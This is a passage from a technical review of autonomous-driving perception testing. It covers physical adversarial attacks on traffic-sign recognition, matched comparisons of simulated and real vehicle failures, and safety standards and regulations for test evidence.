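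The cars started about 50 m from the sign and drove at 5 mph, the speed limit on the roof. Covering that distance takes about 22 seconds at 5 mph and less than four seconds at 30 mph. The worked examples in the same study assume two to five seconds. With a memory time of one second, a hiding attack that works equally well throughout the approach would have to succeed about 97% of the time in each second to hide the sign in half of all approaches at 5 mph, compared with about 83% at 30 mph. The slow speed therefore probably made the attacks look weaker than they would be on a road, unless motion blur at higher speed spoils the patterns. It also makes the result for Car 2 more serious, because two patterns kept a stop sign off its display for the entire approach.

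All of these results concern the dashboard display. The study did not test whether a car would brake, and a driver who sees the sign can stop regardless of what the display shows.

### An appearing attack on two production cars

In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the kind of attack that memory should make easier. Two of the researchers also worked on the four-car study, so the evidence is not fully independent. They used an image generator to make 60 cm posters that a detector classifies as traffic signs but people see more as street art, with a ghost or a panda in place of the lettering. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the posters showed a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs.

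The researchers drove two production cars past posters imitating a 5 km/h speed limit sign and a children-crossing sign, ten times for each scenario. The posters stood either in front of the car or to the side. Between runs, the researchers moved the car away until the previous detection had cleared from its memory. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs.

SysAA and the ordinary share of frames fooled both predict a high success rate for an attack like this. Filmed in sunshine, the speed limit poster fooled YOLOv5 in 97.7% of frames, so memory is not needed to explain the 97% rate on the cars. The stop-sign poster at night would be a better test, because it succeeded in only 47.8% of frames and Ma and colleagues argue that memory would raise this to 100% at system level. However, they tested the production cars only on a sunny afternoon and did not try a hiding attack on the same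 cars for comparison.

Digital transfer was a better predictor here than it had been for FTE. In simulated tests on eight detectors, the stop-sign posters succeeded 82.7% of the time on average. SIB's appearing attack succeeded 98.6% of the time on the detector it was designed for but averaged only 17.0% over all eight. An attack that works on many different detectors probably exploits a weakness they share, which a production system may also have. Two cars are too few to show how reliable digital transfer is as a predictor.

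Ma and colleagues also tested in a driving simulator whether a false stop sign would make a car stop. The car stopped in all ten runs with their poster and in none of the ten with SIB's. They attribute the difference to range, because YOLOv3 detected SIB's pattern only within about 15 m and theirs from as far as 30 m. Yet SysAA had rated SIB's appearing attack at 87.6% on the same detector. That score counts any false sign detected before the car passes it, even if detection comes too late for the car to react.

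## Failures in simulation and failures on physical vehicles

The tests on commercial cars compared a few physical runs with success rates that other teams had measured on other systems. To check a simulator directly, engineers need matched scenarios, in which they run the same driving software with the same road layout and obstacles, once in simulation and once on a vehicle. They can then count the scenarios in which the software fails in both runs, in only one, or in neither.

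### Counting matched failures

Suppose a team runs 200 scenarios both ways and gets these invented results.

| | Fails on the vehicle | Passes on the vehicle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Passes in simulation | 6 | 164 | 170 |
| Total | 18 | 182 | 200 |

The 18 scenarios that fail only in simulation are false alarms, and they make up 60% of the simulated failures. The six that fail only on the vehicle are cases of false confidence. They account for a third of all failures on the vehicle, though only 3.5% of the simulated passes.

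The two tests agree in 176 of the 200 scenarios, or 88%. Predicting a pass every time, without the simulation, would have been right more often, in 91% of scenarios, because failures on the vehicle are rare.

Running all 200 scenarios physically may cost too much. The team could instead repeat the 30 simulated failures and a random 34 of the 170 passes on the vehicle. If one of those 34 fails, the best estimate is that five of the 170 would fail on the vehicle, though the number could be as high as about 22 at one-sided 95% confidence.

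Some disagreement between simulated and physical results comes from variation among the physical runs, not from the simulator. Battery charge, grip and light vary from run to run, and if a car fails a scenario half the time, two physical runs of that scenario will disagree half the time. The team can measure this variation by repeating some of the physical runs.

Matching is also harder in a closed loop than with stored images. If the real car is 5 cm to the left of its virtual copy, the two cameras record different views, so the team can compare whole scenarios but not individual frames.

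### A small car and its virtual copy

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, compared failures in simulation with failures on a physical vehicle using a Donkey Car, an open-source electric car at 1:16 scale that steers by camera. It drove at up to 1.4 m/s around an indoor track 11 m long and 52 cm wide. The researchers made a virtual copy by importing a high-resolution photograph of the track into a simulator and matching the virtual camera's height, field of view and frame rate to those of the real one.

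The researchers tested three neural network designs that turn images into a steering angle: DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch. They drove 30 laps by hand on the real track and 30 on the virtual one, then trained a separate version of each design on each set of laps, so the real and virtual cars ran different networks. All six networks then completed 50 laps without leaving the track. Training on virtual laps kept the virtual car from failing merely because rendered images were new to it, but a difference between the two cars may therefore come from their training rather than the simulator.

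The simulator always has the car's exact position, but the real car had no instrument to measure its own. The researchers therefore used an image generator to make simulated pictures look real, labeled each picture with the car's known position, and trained another network to estimate position from the pictures. On real photographs, its average error was 2.34 cm, about 4% of the track's width. The car was standing still in those photographs, so the error may be larger when it moves.

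### Filters applied to a moving car's camera

The main test used 19 corruptions at five severity levels on each of the three designs, giving 285 matched pairs of laps, one simulated and one physical. In both environments, software applied the corruption to every camera frame as the car drove. The physical car never drove through real fog or snow, so the experiment compares how a real and a virtual car respond to the same image corruptions.

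The table counts every lap in which the car left the track, even if it returned.

| Corruption | Pairs | Failed in simulation | Failed on the real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 75% | 72% |
| Blur | 75 | 72% | 83% |
| Weather | 60 | 93% | 88% |
| Brightness, contrast, saturation | 45 | 60% | 84% |
| Reduced resolution | 45 | 33% | 22% |
| All | 285 | 69% | 72% |

The overall failure rates in simulation and on the real car are only three percentage points apart, but this is partly because differences in opposite directions cancel out. The real car failed more often under blur and changes of brightness, and slightly less often under the other three kinds of corruption. Real images already contain some blur and uneven light, which may be why adding more did greater harm.

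Failures on the real car were also more serious. The real car left the track without recovering in 191 laps, compared with 152 in simulation. Stocco and colleagues score severity from 0, for a clean lap, to 15, for leaving the track for good in the first of its five sectors. The average score was 37% higher on the real car for DAVE-2 and 29% higher for Chauffeur, but only 2% higher for Epoch.

DAVE-2 failed least often both in simulation and on the real car, followed by Chauffeur and then Epoch. But the gap in failure rate between DAVE-2 and Epoch was 21 percentage points in simulation and only six on the real car. The matching order could also be chance, since two unrelated tests would put three designs in the same order one time in six.

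For individual cases, the study compares severity rather than pass/fail results. Severity was the same in 58% of pairs, worse on the real car in 27% and worse in simulation in 15%. Readers can reconstruct a pass/fail table from the study's separate figures for laps that passed in simulation, but only approximately, because it gives the number of simulated passes as 86 in one place and 88 in another.

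| | Failed on the real car | Passed on the real car |
|---|---|---|
| Failed in simulation | 181 | 18 |
| Passed in simulation | 25 | 61 |

The simulated and physical results agree in about 85% of pairs, well above the 59% expected from two unrelated tests with these failure rates. Simulated failures were more reliable than simulated passes. Only about 9% of the failures were false alarms, while 29% of the passes failed on the real car. DAVE-2 looked the most robust in simulation, but its passes were the least reliable. It accounts for most of the missed failures, with 16 of its 37 simulated passes failing physically, compared with one of Epoch's 19. Each combination had only one lap per environment, so some of these disagreements may be ordinary variation between runs.

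The researchers also looked for a way to find the hidden failures with fewer laps on the real car. They ran each network several times on the same image, switching off random parts of the network each time, and used the variation in the steering angle as a measure of its uncertainty. Repeating only the simulated passes with above-median uncertainty would have taken 42 laps on the real car instead of 86 and found 21 of the 25 hidden failures.

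Two of the study's reported benefits need correcting. This method misses four of the 21 severe failures, or 19%. The study reports 5% because it divides those four by all 86 laps. It also reports a time saving of about 13 hours, but 44 laps at the stated average of five minutes take less than four hours.

### Adversarial perturbations in the camera stream

In the other 36 pairs, Stocco and colleagues used an adversarial perturbation, a single pattern optimised to push the network's steering to the left or the right. They applied it at normal or double strength, either throughout the lap or only near curves. They used software to add the pattern to each frame after the real camera had recorded it, rather than printing the pattern. The attack was therefore digital, although the camera, motor and track were physical.

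The attack made the car leave the track in 32 of 36 simulated laps and 22 of 36 physical ones. DAVE-2 failed all 12 laps in each environment, and Epoch failed 12 in simulation and 10 on the real car. Chauffeur failed eight in simulation and none on the real car. No attack was more severe on the real car than in simulation, and 16 were less severe.

The researchers infer from this that developers can reliably test adversarial attacks in simulation alone. That would be reasonable if systems that passed in simulation reliably passed on the road, but only four of the 36 laps passed in simulation. All four also passed on the real car, but with so few laps, the true failure rate on the real car after a simulated pass could still be as high as 53% (one-sided 95% confidence). DAVE-2's 12 simulated laps already had the maximum severity score, so its score could not have been worse on the real car.

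Simulation also poorly predicted which designs were vulnerable. A developer who relied on it would have rejected Chauffeur, although the attack never defeated that design in physical tests. Stocco and colleagues say in the study that the simulated failures do not correlate with the real ones.

They suggest that natural noise in real images weakened the attack. Because the networks were trained separately, the patterns the real cars faced may instead have been weaker, or those cars' networks harder to fool. The method fits each pattern to the training images of the network under attack, so the real and virtual cars presumably faced different patterns as well as running different networks.

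None of this is evidence about printed patterns. McAfee's test with tape on a speed limit sign showed that a production camera can be easier to fool than a laboratory classifier.

### Virtual obstacles in a real camera image

A real car can also be driven while software supplies some of its sensor input. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compares four kinds of test on a small car of the same make. In pure simulation, both the car and its sensors were virtual. In the vehicle-in-the-loop test, a real car moved around a room while its driving software received rendered images that matched its measured position. In mixed reality, the software received the real camera image with virtual obstacles blended into it. The fourth test was fully physical.

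The researchers used two driving systems. One was a DAVE-2 network trained on real camera images from the first room. The other had separate parts for perception, planning and control, and detected obstacles by grouping points from a depth sensor with a 5 m range. An easy course had obstacles on the straights, and a hard one had an obstacle on a bend and another just after it. A third course was in a room that was not in the network's training images. The table gives the number of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

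| Course | System | Physical | Simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Camera | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easy | Depth sensor | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard | Camera | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard | Depth sensor | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| New room | Camera | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |
| New room | Depth sensor | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 |

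For the camera system, simulation's errors on the hard course were all false alarms, and its errors in the new room were all missed failures. Because the error changed direction, an engineer could not correct it with a fixed safety margin. The network was trained on real images, so the rendered images may have caused the false alarms on the hard course. The researchers think simulation missed the failures in the new room because its visuals stayed the same and left out the unfamiliar surroundings that caused errors in the real camera system.

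To find the cause of the depth-sensor system's physical failures, the researchers bypassed perception and gave the planner the exact positions of the obstacles. The system then passed all eight runs on the hard course, both in simulation and on the real car. Perception errors had therefore caused the physical failures, and the simulator had not reproduced them.

The vehicle-in-the-loop results also suggest that differences in perception mattered more than differences in motion. Given the same commands, the virtual car travelled 30% too far and turned left with a radius of 0.98 m instead of 1.79 m. Putting a real car in the loop almost eliminated these errors, which was inevitable because the car was being compared with itself. But its path on the hard course came no closer to the path from the physical test.

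The Fréchet distance measures how much two paths differ. It is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other, from start to end, without either turning back. For the camera system, this distance was 3.25 m in simulation, 3.55 m with the vehicle in the loop and 0.30 m in mixed reality. For the depth-sensor system, it was 1.37 m, 1.49 m and 0.84 m, respectively.

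Sensor agreement improved along with behaviour. The researchers compared camera images by structural similarity, which scores local brightness, contrast and pattern and equals 1 for identical images. In scenes with obstacles, rendered images scored 0.21 against real ones and mixed images scored 0.93. For lane markings, the scores were 0.23 and 0.81. The average depth error fell from about 11 cm to 4 cm.

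The camera scores are high partly because most of a mixed image is the real image, so they are weak evidence that a virtual obstacle looks real or stands in the right place. A separate check compared the outlines of virtual and real obstacles by intersection over union. The result was 0.90 for a single obstacle 1.2 m ahead, but only 0.29 for two obstacles at 1.6 m, below the usual threshold of 0.5 for a match.

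The experiment therefore suggests that sensor agreement and behaviour are linked, but it does not establish how much agreement is enough. It tested only two levels of camera realism, fully rendered and mostly real, and the researchers measured similarity in separate recordings, not in the runs that failed. The samples were also so small that four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate from 16% to 84%. Mixed reality and physical driving had equal failure counts, but their true rates could still differ greatly. The paths are better evidence that the two kinds of test produce similar failures, because the depth-sensor system hit an obstacle at the same place in both.

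### Offline scores and closed-loop driving

A digital test on stored images can disagree with a driving test even when the driving is simulated. Suppose a car drives at 1.4 m/s on the 52 cm wide track, and its heading is wrong by 2 degrees in every frame. If the errors alternate between left and right, they cancel out and the car stays near the middle. If they are all to the left, their average size is the same, but with nothing to correct them the car drifts 4.9 cm each second, and its centre reaches the edge of the track in just over five seconds.

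As Stocco and colleagues summarise it, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), by Haq, Shin and colleagues, found that offline tests gave more optimistic results than closed-loop tests because small steering errors that looked acceptable one by one added up to safety violations. The closed-loop tests ran in a simulator, so using a real vehicle adds another source of disagreement between test results.

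The small-car experiment provides some physical evidence. In driving without corruptions, the distributions of the real and virtual cars' steering angles were statistically indistinguishable for all three designs. The differences in the cars' positions on the track were statistically significant, though they were large for Chauffeur, small for DAVE-2 and negligible for Epoch. The real car made sharper corrections, possibly because of noisier images or the delay between a steering command and the movement of the wheels.

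Comparing only steering angles would therefore have made the simulator look more faithful than it was, partly because a distribution of angles doesn't record the order in which they occurred. Two cars can turn left by 10 degrees equally often over a lap even if one does so in the wrong places.

Offline tests can also be too pessimistic. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, the car still stopped for signs even though its detector missed them in many frames. Developers cannot predict either kind of disagreement from the size of the offline error, so they cannot turn an offline score into a driving result by adding a fixed correction.

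### Whether small cars represent full-size ones

Small-scale cars have real cameras, motors and delays, and they can crash repeatedly at little cost. Some proportions also roughly match those of full-size driving, such as how far the car moves between camera frames relative to the width of its lane. The car in *Mind the Gap!* moved up to 6.7 cm between frames at 21 frames a second, or 13% of the track's width. A full-size car at 30 mph with a camera recording 20 frames a second moves 19% of the width of a 3.5 m lane between frames.

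Testing a small car on an indoor track does not reproduce the light and distances of a real road. The camera does not have to work through a wet windshield, cope with low sun or detect a small, distant sign. A depth sensor with a range of 5 m also differs greatly from a roof-mounted lidar that has to work in rain. The 2025 study by Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledges that a small car may not reproduce a full-size car's suspension or mass distribution.

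The open-source simulator was not fully photorealistic, so it may have shown a larger reality gap than a commercial simulator would. The simple indoor scenes may have understated the gap because they left out most of the conditions that degrade real images. The researchers expect full-size vehicles to have similar problems to a different degree, but they did not test this.

The experiments are therefore good evidence that simulation can hide perception failures, and that correcting a car's motion does not fix this, but their percentages should not be used in a safety case for a road vehicle. A developer could use a small car to find which kinds of scenario give different results in simulation, then repeat those scenarios with a full-size car.

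### What 235 studies measured

The October 2026 mapping by Lambertenghi and colleagues shows how unusual such comparisons are. They searched for peer-reviewed studies published since 2018 that measured or tried to reduce the reality gap in testing driving systems, and selected 235 from 4,195 publications. Of these, 76% try to reduce the gap, and some of those also measure it. The other 24% only measure it.

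Nearly all the studies (94%) report validation or measurement, and 132 compare simulation with reality directly or in matched conditions. But they usually compare properties of the sensor data or of the car's movement. The mapping sorts these measurements into four families: sensors and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies report measurements from more than one family, nine from at least three, and three from all four.

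A study that uses only one family of measures cannot show how a difference in the camera image affects the car's path and then the test result. For example, if a new renderer doubles the similarity between simulated and real images, a study that measures only that similarity cannot show whether the driving system now brakes at the right moment. Even the 61 studies may not establish this connection, because a study can report both image quality and collisions without testing whether one affects the other.

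Only eight studies report pass/fail or disengagement rates. A disengagement occurs when the automated system hands over control or a person takes it back. The mapping recommends benchmarks of paired runs that publish the full pass/fail table and separate routine scenarios from those close to the acceptance limit. The separation matters because a tiny timing error can change the verdict when a car stops 5 cm from an obstacle, but not when it stops 5 m away. Outsiders can seldom build such a table, since 80% of the studies report no public code, data or other material.

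Full-size vehicles appear in 76 studies and small vehicles or robots in nine. Only one study examines whether a small vehicle is a valid substitute for a full-size one. The full-size tests most often concern how the car moves or how the driving system behaves, so not all 76 studies test whether simulated perception failures recur on the road.

The search excluded company reports and manufacturers' unpublished internal comparisons. Stocco is also an author of the mapping and both small-car experiments, so the three are not independent evidence.

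### Difficulties reported by practitioners

Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine people who develop or test driving systems at nine companies in six countries for *In the Driver's Seat* (July 2026). They recruited seven of them through existing contacts and did not inspect the companies' tests, so they could identify problems from the interviews but not determine how common those problems are.

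The interviewees considered perception particularly hard to test in simulation. Two of them said lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour are expensive or difficult to reproduce, and errors in perception can spread to planning and control. The interviewees judged a simulator by its purpose. A simulator may be adequate for checking whether a planner leaves enough room for a cyclist but useless for checking whether the camera detects the cyclist.

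One engineer said that converting and compressing a network to fit the limited computer in a car can create a gap between simulation and road results that is unrelated to rendering. The converted network may behave differently from the original. A company that tests the original in simulation and the compressed version on the road is comparing two different systems, much as the small-car experiment compared networks with different training.

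Another interviewee described critical failures that occur only occasionally and are hard to reproduce under identical conditions. If a car fails in one physical run out of ten, three runs in a row will show no failure 73% of the time, and an engineer might wrongly record a failure found in simulation as a false alarm.

### Neural rendering

Several interviewees hoped that better rendering would narrow the gap. Neural rendering reconstructs a scene from recorded images, and often lidar data, instead of having artists or software model every object. A neural radiance field is a network that estimates the colour and density at each point in the scene. 3D Gaussian splatting, a newer method, represents the scene as a very large number of soft, coloured blobs. Both methods can produce views from positions the camera never occupied.

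This solves part of the problem with hand-built scenes, because cracks, faded paint and cluttered backgrounds come from the actual street. It should help most when the simulated car stays close to the recorded route. If the car swerves 2 m to the left, the software has to fill in surfaces that no camera recorded from that side. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn in their mapping that a learned simulator can match its recordings and still be wrong once the car leaves the recorded path.

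The practitioners interviewed by Song and colleagues reported that Gaussian splatting still has difficulty with physical materials, reflections and objects that change shape. These weaknesses affect cases that matter for safety, such as pedestrians, whose bodies change shape with every step, and reflective jackets. Reconstructing a reflective jacket from a daylight recording raises the same problem as darkening a daytime photograph.

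Generated images may also contain objects or textures that were never there. Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025) list such artefacts among the remaining problems, along with longer computing times and the fact that better images do not correct the virtual car's steering or brakes. In their experiment, poor perception did more harm than poor motion, so better images could still be worthwhile.

Of the 179 studies in the mapping that try to reduce the gap, only six use neural rendering, while 21 use mixed reality. Neither the mapping nor the interviews report a matched-failure table for neural rendering. In a suitable experiment, engineers would drive the same street twice, once in the middle of the lane and once a metre to the side. They would reconstruct the scene from the first drive, render it along the path of the second, and compare the detector's errors on the rendered and recorded images.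 They would then need closed-loop runs to find out whether the same scenarios made the car fail.

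## What safety standards and regulators ask of test evidence

Manufacturers present test results to assessors and regulators as part of a safety case. Laws, standards and consumer ratings set out what those results have to cover. Laws and binding regulations determine whether a manufacturer may sell a car. Standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are voluntary unless a law or a contract refers to them. Consumer ratings have no legal force, but a poor one can reduce a manufacturer's sales.

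### One claim about pedestrians at night

A safety case starts from a claim, for example that a car will stop for an adult pedestrian in its lane at night. The context is the set of conditions under which the claim has to hold, which here might be unlit urban roads, dry weather, low beams on, a clean windshield and a speed of up to 50 km/h.

The argument breaks the claim into smaller ones that engineers can test. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), a car braking at 6 m/s² needs 16.1 m to stop. If the tracker takes 0.2 seconds to open a track and the brakes take another 0.3 seconds to respond, the car travels 6.9 m before it starts to slow. The detector therefore has to find the pedestrian from at least 23 m away. The table lists the smaller claims and some evidence that could support them.

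| Smaller claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The detector finds the pedestrian from 23 m away, in enough consecutive frames to open a track | Labelled night recordings, darkened images, track runs with a dummy |
| The software orders full braking as soon as the track opens | Replayed recordings, closed-loop simulation |
| The brakes stop the car within 16.1 m of taking effect | Track tests of the car |
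| The car recognises when it is outside the stated context | Tests with rain or a dirty lens |

Darkened images support the first of these only if the detector's results on them predict its results at night, and that claim needs its own evidence. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Assurance 2.0, which makes such "side claims" explicit and requires developers to look for "defeaters", or reasons the argument might be wrong. The IIHS tests, in which two production cars hit a dummy wearing reflective strips, would be a defeater here. The manufacturer could test its own car with reflective clothing, improve the detector or openly accept the remaining risk, but it could not realistically exclude road workers from the context.

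Many companies draw the safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Chen and colleagues point out that the notation organises an argument but gives little help in judging whether the evidence is good enough, and that companies sometimes draw the tree only after making their decisions.

### Four reasons for missing the same stop sign

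The standard that applies to a missed detection depends on its cause. In each row of this table, the car fails to detect the same stop sign.

| Cause | Document | Typical test |
|---|---|---|
| A memory fault corrupts the camera image | ISO 26262 | Cause the fault deliberately and check the response |
| A low sun dazzles a camera that has no fault | ISO 21448 | Approach signs in glare |
| The training images included too few signs in low sun | ISO/PAS 8800, with ISO 21448 | Check the dataset, then test on separate images |
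| Someone has put an adversarial sticker on the sign | ISO/SAE 21434 | Attack the system and estimate the effort an attacker needs |

ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate a hazard by its severity (S0 to S3), how often the car is in a situation where it matters (E1 to E4), and how hard it is for the driver to prevent harm (C0 to C3). If all three ratings are at least 1, their sum determines the required integrity level. A sum of 10 means level D, the strictest, while 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Lower sums are classed as QM, for which ordinary quality management is enough.

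A perception component rated QM can still cause harm. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that mistakes an ordinary road for the motorway beside it and offers hands-off driving. The paper rates the hazard S2, E2 and C2, which adds up to 6, or QM. ISO 21448 still requires the developer to assess the remaining risk, because someone could be hurt and the driver might not prevent it.

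Controllability is also hard to apply to a driverless car. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard defines it by the driver's timely reaction, and proposes instead assessing how reliably the vehicle can hand over to a backup system and reach a safe state.

Camera tests typical of ISO 26262 include freezing the image or corrupting the memory to see whether the car recognises the fault in time. They do not cover a camera that works as designed but cannot see a sign against the sun, which is covered by ISO 21448, known as SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"). The glare is a triggering condition because it exposes a weakness in the camera or the detector and so leads to a hazard.

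ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) summarises the relevant clauses. Developers identify triggering conditions (clause 7), plan their testing (clause 9), show that the system handles the known hazardous scenarios (clause 10) and search for unknown ones (clause 11). A corruption benchmark with a glare filter mainly serves clause 10, since someone had to think of glare to write the filter. Long road drives and randomised simulation are better suited to clause 11.

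The developer also has to set a limit for acceptable risk and justify it, for example by comparison with a competent human driver. Abbaspour and colleagues illustrate this with a limit of one undesired event per million kilometres. To support that limit with 95% confidence, a car would have to drive about 3 million kilometres without such an event. ISO 21448 gives neither a universal limit nor a rate for converting simulated kilometres to real ones.

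ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for vehicle cybersecurity, requires engineers to identify what an attacker could do and estimate how much harm would follow and how feasible the attack is, given the time, expertise, equipment and access it needs. They combine harm and feasibility into a risk rating, then decide whether to reduce the risk or accept it. The standard does not prescribe a test for adversarial stickers.

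Glare and stickers therefore need different evidence. Engineers can estimate how many hours a year a car drives into a low sun and multiply that by its failure rate in glare. Stickers have no natural frequency, so the useful measurements are how much the attacker needs to know about the detector and how reliably the best available pattern works.

The boundary between safety and security is less clear in practice. McAfee's 2-inch strip of tape made two Teslas read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. The same strip would be a security matter if someone put it there to mislead cars, but a triggering condition under ISO 21448 if it were left over from a poster, even though the camera would record the same image. A company with separate safety and security teams could easily leave such a case untested because each team assumes the other is responsible for it.

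### AI elements and the whole safety case

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for components that use AI. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. It covers the whole life of an AI component, including its safety requirements, training data, testing and monitoring after release. Hodge and colleagues say it sets out what developers must achieve but leaves open how they verify and measure it.

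Abbaspour and colleagues show how difficult it is to fill that gap. Their example is software that checks whether a car is still inside its operational design domain. They require it to lose less than 1% of its accuracy under GPS errors of up to 5 m, "moderate camera noise" and light to moderate rain or fog. A tester can reproduce the GPS error because it is given in metres, but the noise and weather levels have no units, and "severity 3" in a corruption benchmark has the same problem.

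Their accuracy requirement also depends on what counts as one false classification. The software must be right at least 99% of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. It reports at least five times a second, which is at least 180,000 reports in ten hours. At that minimum rate, 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 wrong reports, so the other limit is far stricter if every wrong report counts as a false classification. If a false classification instead means an unbroken run of wrong reports, a single one could last six minutes without violating either limit. The example is only a proof of concept, but an ambiguity like this in a real requirement would let two test teams reach opposite verdicts from the same recording.

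UL 4600, published by the safety organisation UL, applies to the safety case for an autonomous product as a whole. Shinde and colleagues describe it as non-prescriptive and based on evidence. It lists topics the safety case must address, but doesn't set a pass mark for perception or require a particular simulator. A developer may therefore use a digital benchmark as evidence, but must explain why the result applies to the car and roads in question.

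### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learned component. Teams apply it alongside development, and a poor result at one stage can send them back to an earlier one. They first address robustness when they set requirements, long before they run a benchmark.

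| Stage | What the team does | Where robustness enters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Defines the component's task and its place in the system | The list of conditions the component will meet |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turns system-level needs into measurable requirements | Limits on errors across light, distance, angle and weather |
| 3. Data | Specifies and collects data for training and testing | Enough examples of the difficult conditions |
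| 4. Learning | Chooses, trains and tunes the model | Robust training and early benchmark scores |
| 5. Verification | Tests the finished model against the requirements, using separate data | Corruption scores, certificates and results from real cameras |
| 6. Deployment | Integrates the model and checks how the system behaves | Closed-loop tests, vehicle tests and run-time monitoring |

For the pedestrian claim, stage 1 would give stage 2 the requirement to stop from 50 km/h, and stage 2 would turn it into a detection distance of 23 m at a stated light level. A requirement such as "the detector shall keep 90% of its average precision on darkened images" would be easier to test but would have no clear connection to stopping the car.

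Separate test data does not remove every source of false confidence. A team could use the same filter to darken one set of photographs for training and another for verification. The two sets would share no photographs, but neither would contain the sensor noise of a real night. After retraining, DeepTest's network improved on new images with the same fog filter, which shows how a model can learn the filter. The team could guard against this by including real night recordings in the verification data.

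According to Chen and colleagues, the evidence AMLAS requires is complex and expensive to produce. They also note that the method focuses on development, offers less guidance on systems that keep learning after release, and has few tools to automate the work.

### How UN and EU rules treat simulation

Regulators have recently begun to set rules for the credibility of simulations. On June 24, 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted a regulation for driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The regulation, now UN Regulation No. 185, covers passenger and goods vehicles of all sizes and two classes of light vehicle, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle rules. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must have an audited safety management system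 and that their test environments, including virtual ones, must meet strict credibility criteria.

UN Regulations apply under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's approvals. Governments have six months to object to a new regulation, so No. 185 could not take effect before about the end of 2026. The United States belongs instead to a separate 1998 agreement on global technical regulations, and a parallel text for that agreement went to a vote at the same June session. A country that votes for a global technical regulation commits to starting its own rulemaking, but the text does not bind manufacturers there until it becomes national law.

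The parallel text requires virtual, track and road tests and a safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). It has few fixed pass marks. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's review of the draft, says it relies on safety assurance rather than stated performance metrics, and that authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or additional tests. Japan's representative said at a March 2026 session that both UN drafts depend more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring in service than on strict test methods, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the session.

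The credibility requirement also applies to physical tests. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* lists simulation toolchains, track testing and real-world testing among the methods whose credibility a manufacturer must demonstrate. This is sensible because a track test with a badly made dummy or in unusually good light can also mislead.

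A simulation toolchain is the set of programs that produce a simulated test, including models of the road, the light, the camera and the car. GlobalAutoRegs lists a proposed amendment from June 2026 that would require manufacturers to document each toolchain's scope and identify its limitations. Reporting toolchains separately is useful because a program that models braking accurately may model headlamps badly.

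The EU already had binding rules of this kind in Regulation 2022/1426, which the European Commission adopted in August 2022. The regulation governs the approval of fully automated vehicles and includes principles for assessing a virtual toolchain. These principles cover what the toolchain can do, how accurately it reproduces reality, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what expertise its users need, and whether it suits the tests. The manufacturer must verify the software, validate its results against physical data and describe the uncertainty.

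Verification and validation are different checks. If an engineer programs a simulator to make headlamp light fall off with the square of distance, verification checks that the light at 40 m is a quarter of the light at 20 m. Validation checks whether the simulated camera detects a pedestrian from about the same distance as a real camera does. The simulator could pass verification and fail validation, for instance because its simulated pedestrian reflects too much light.

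Suppose a manufacturer runs the same 20 night tests in simulation and with a real car, and the simulated car detects the pedestrian from up to 6 m farther away. The pedestrian claim requires detection from 23 m, so the manufacturer could require the simulated car to detect the pedestrian from at least 29 m. That margin would be justified only for scenarios similar to the 20 tested, since the simulator's errors in the small-car experiment changed direction from one course to another.

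Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer proposes and justifies how accurate its simulator needs to be, and the approval authority judges whether this is enough. The regulation sets no single maximum error for all simulators. Approval also includes physical tests on a track and, where appropriate, on public roads. These tests confirm only selected results from the safety case, because an authority could not repeat thousands of simulated scenarios with a real vehicle.

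UN working groups are also considering whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in other vehicle regulations. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they still have to agree on levels of credibility, how to handle uncertainty and safety margins, and what qualifications the authorities' staff need. An authority that cannot examine a simulator in detail would have to rely largely on the manufacturer's description of it.

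### The US emergency-braking rule

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which NHTSA issued in 2024, is legally binding and requires automatic emergency braking on new light vehicles. It specifies physical tests with a clear result, which is whether the car touches the target.

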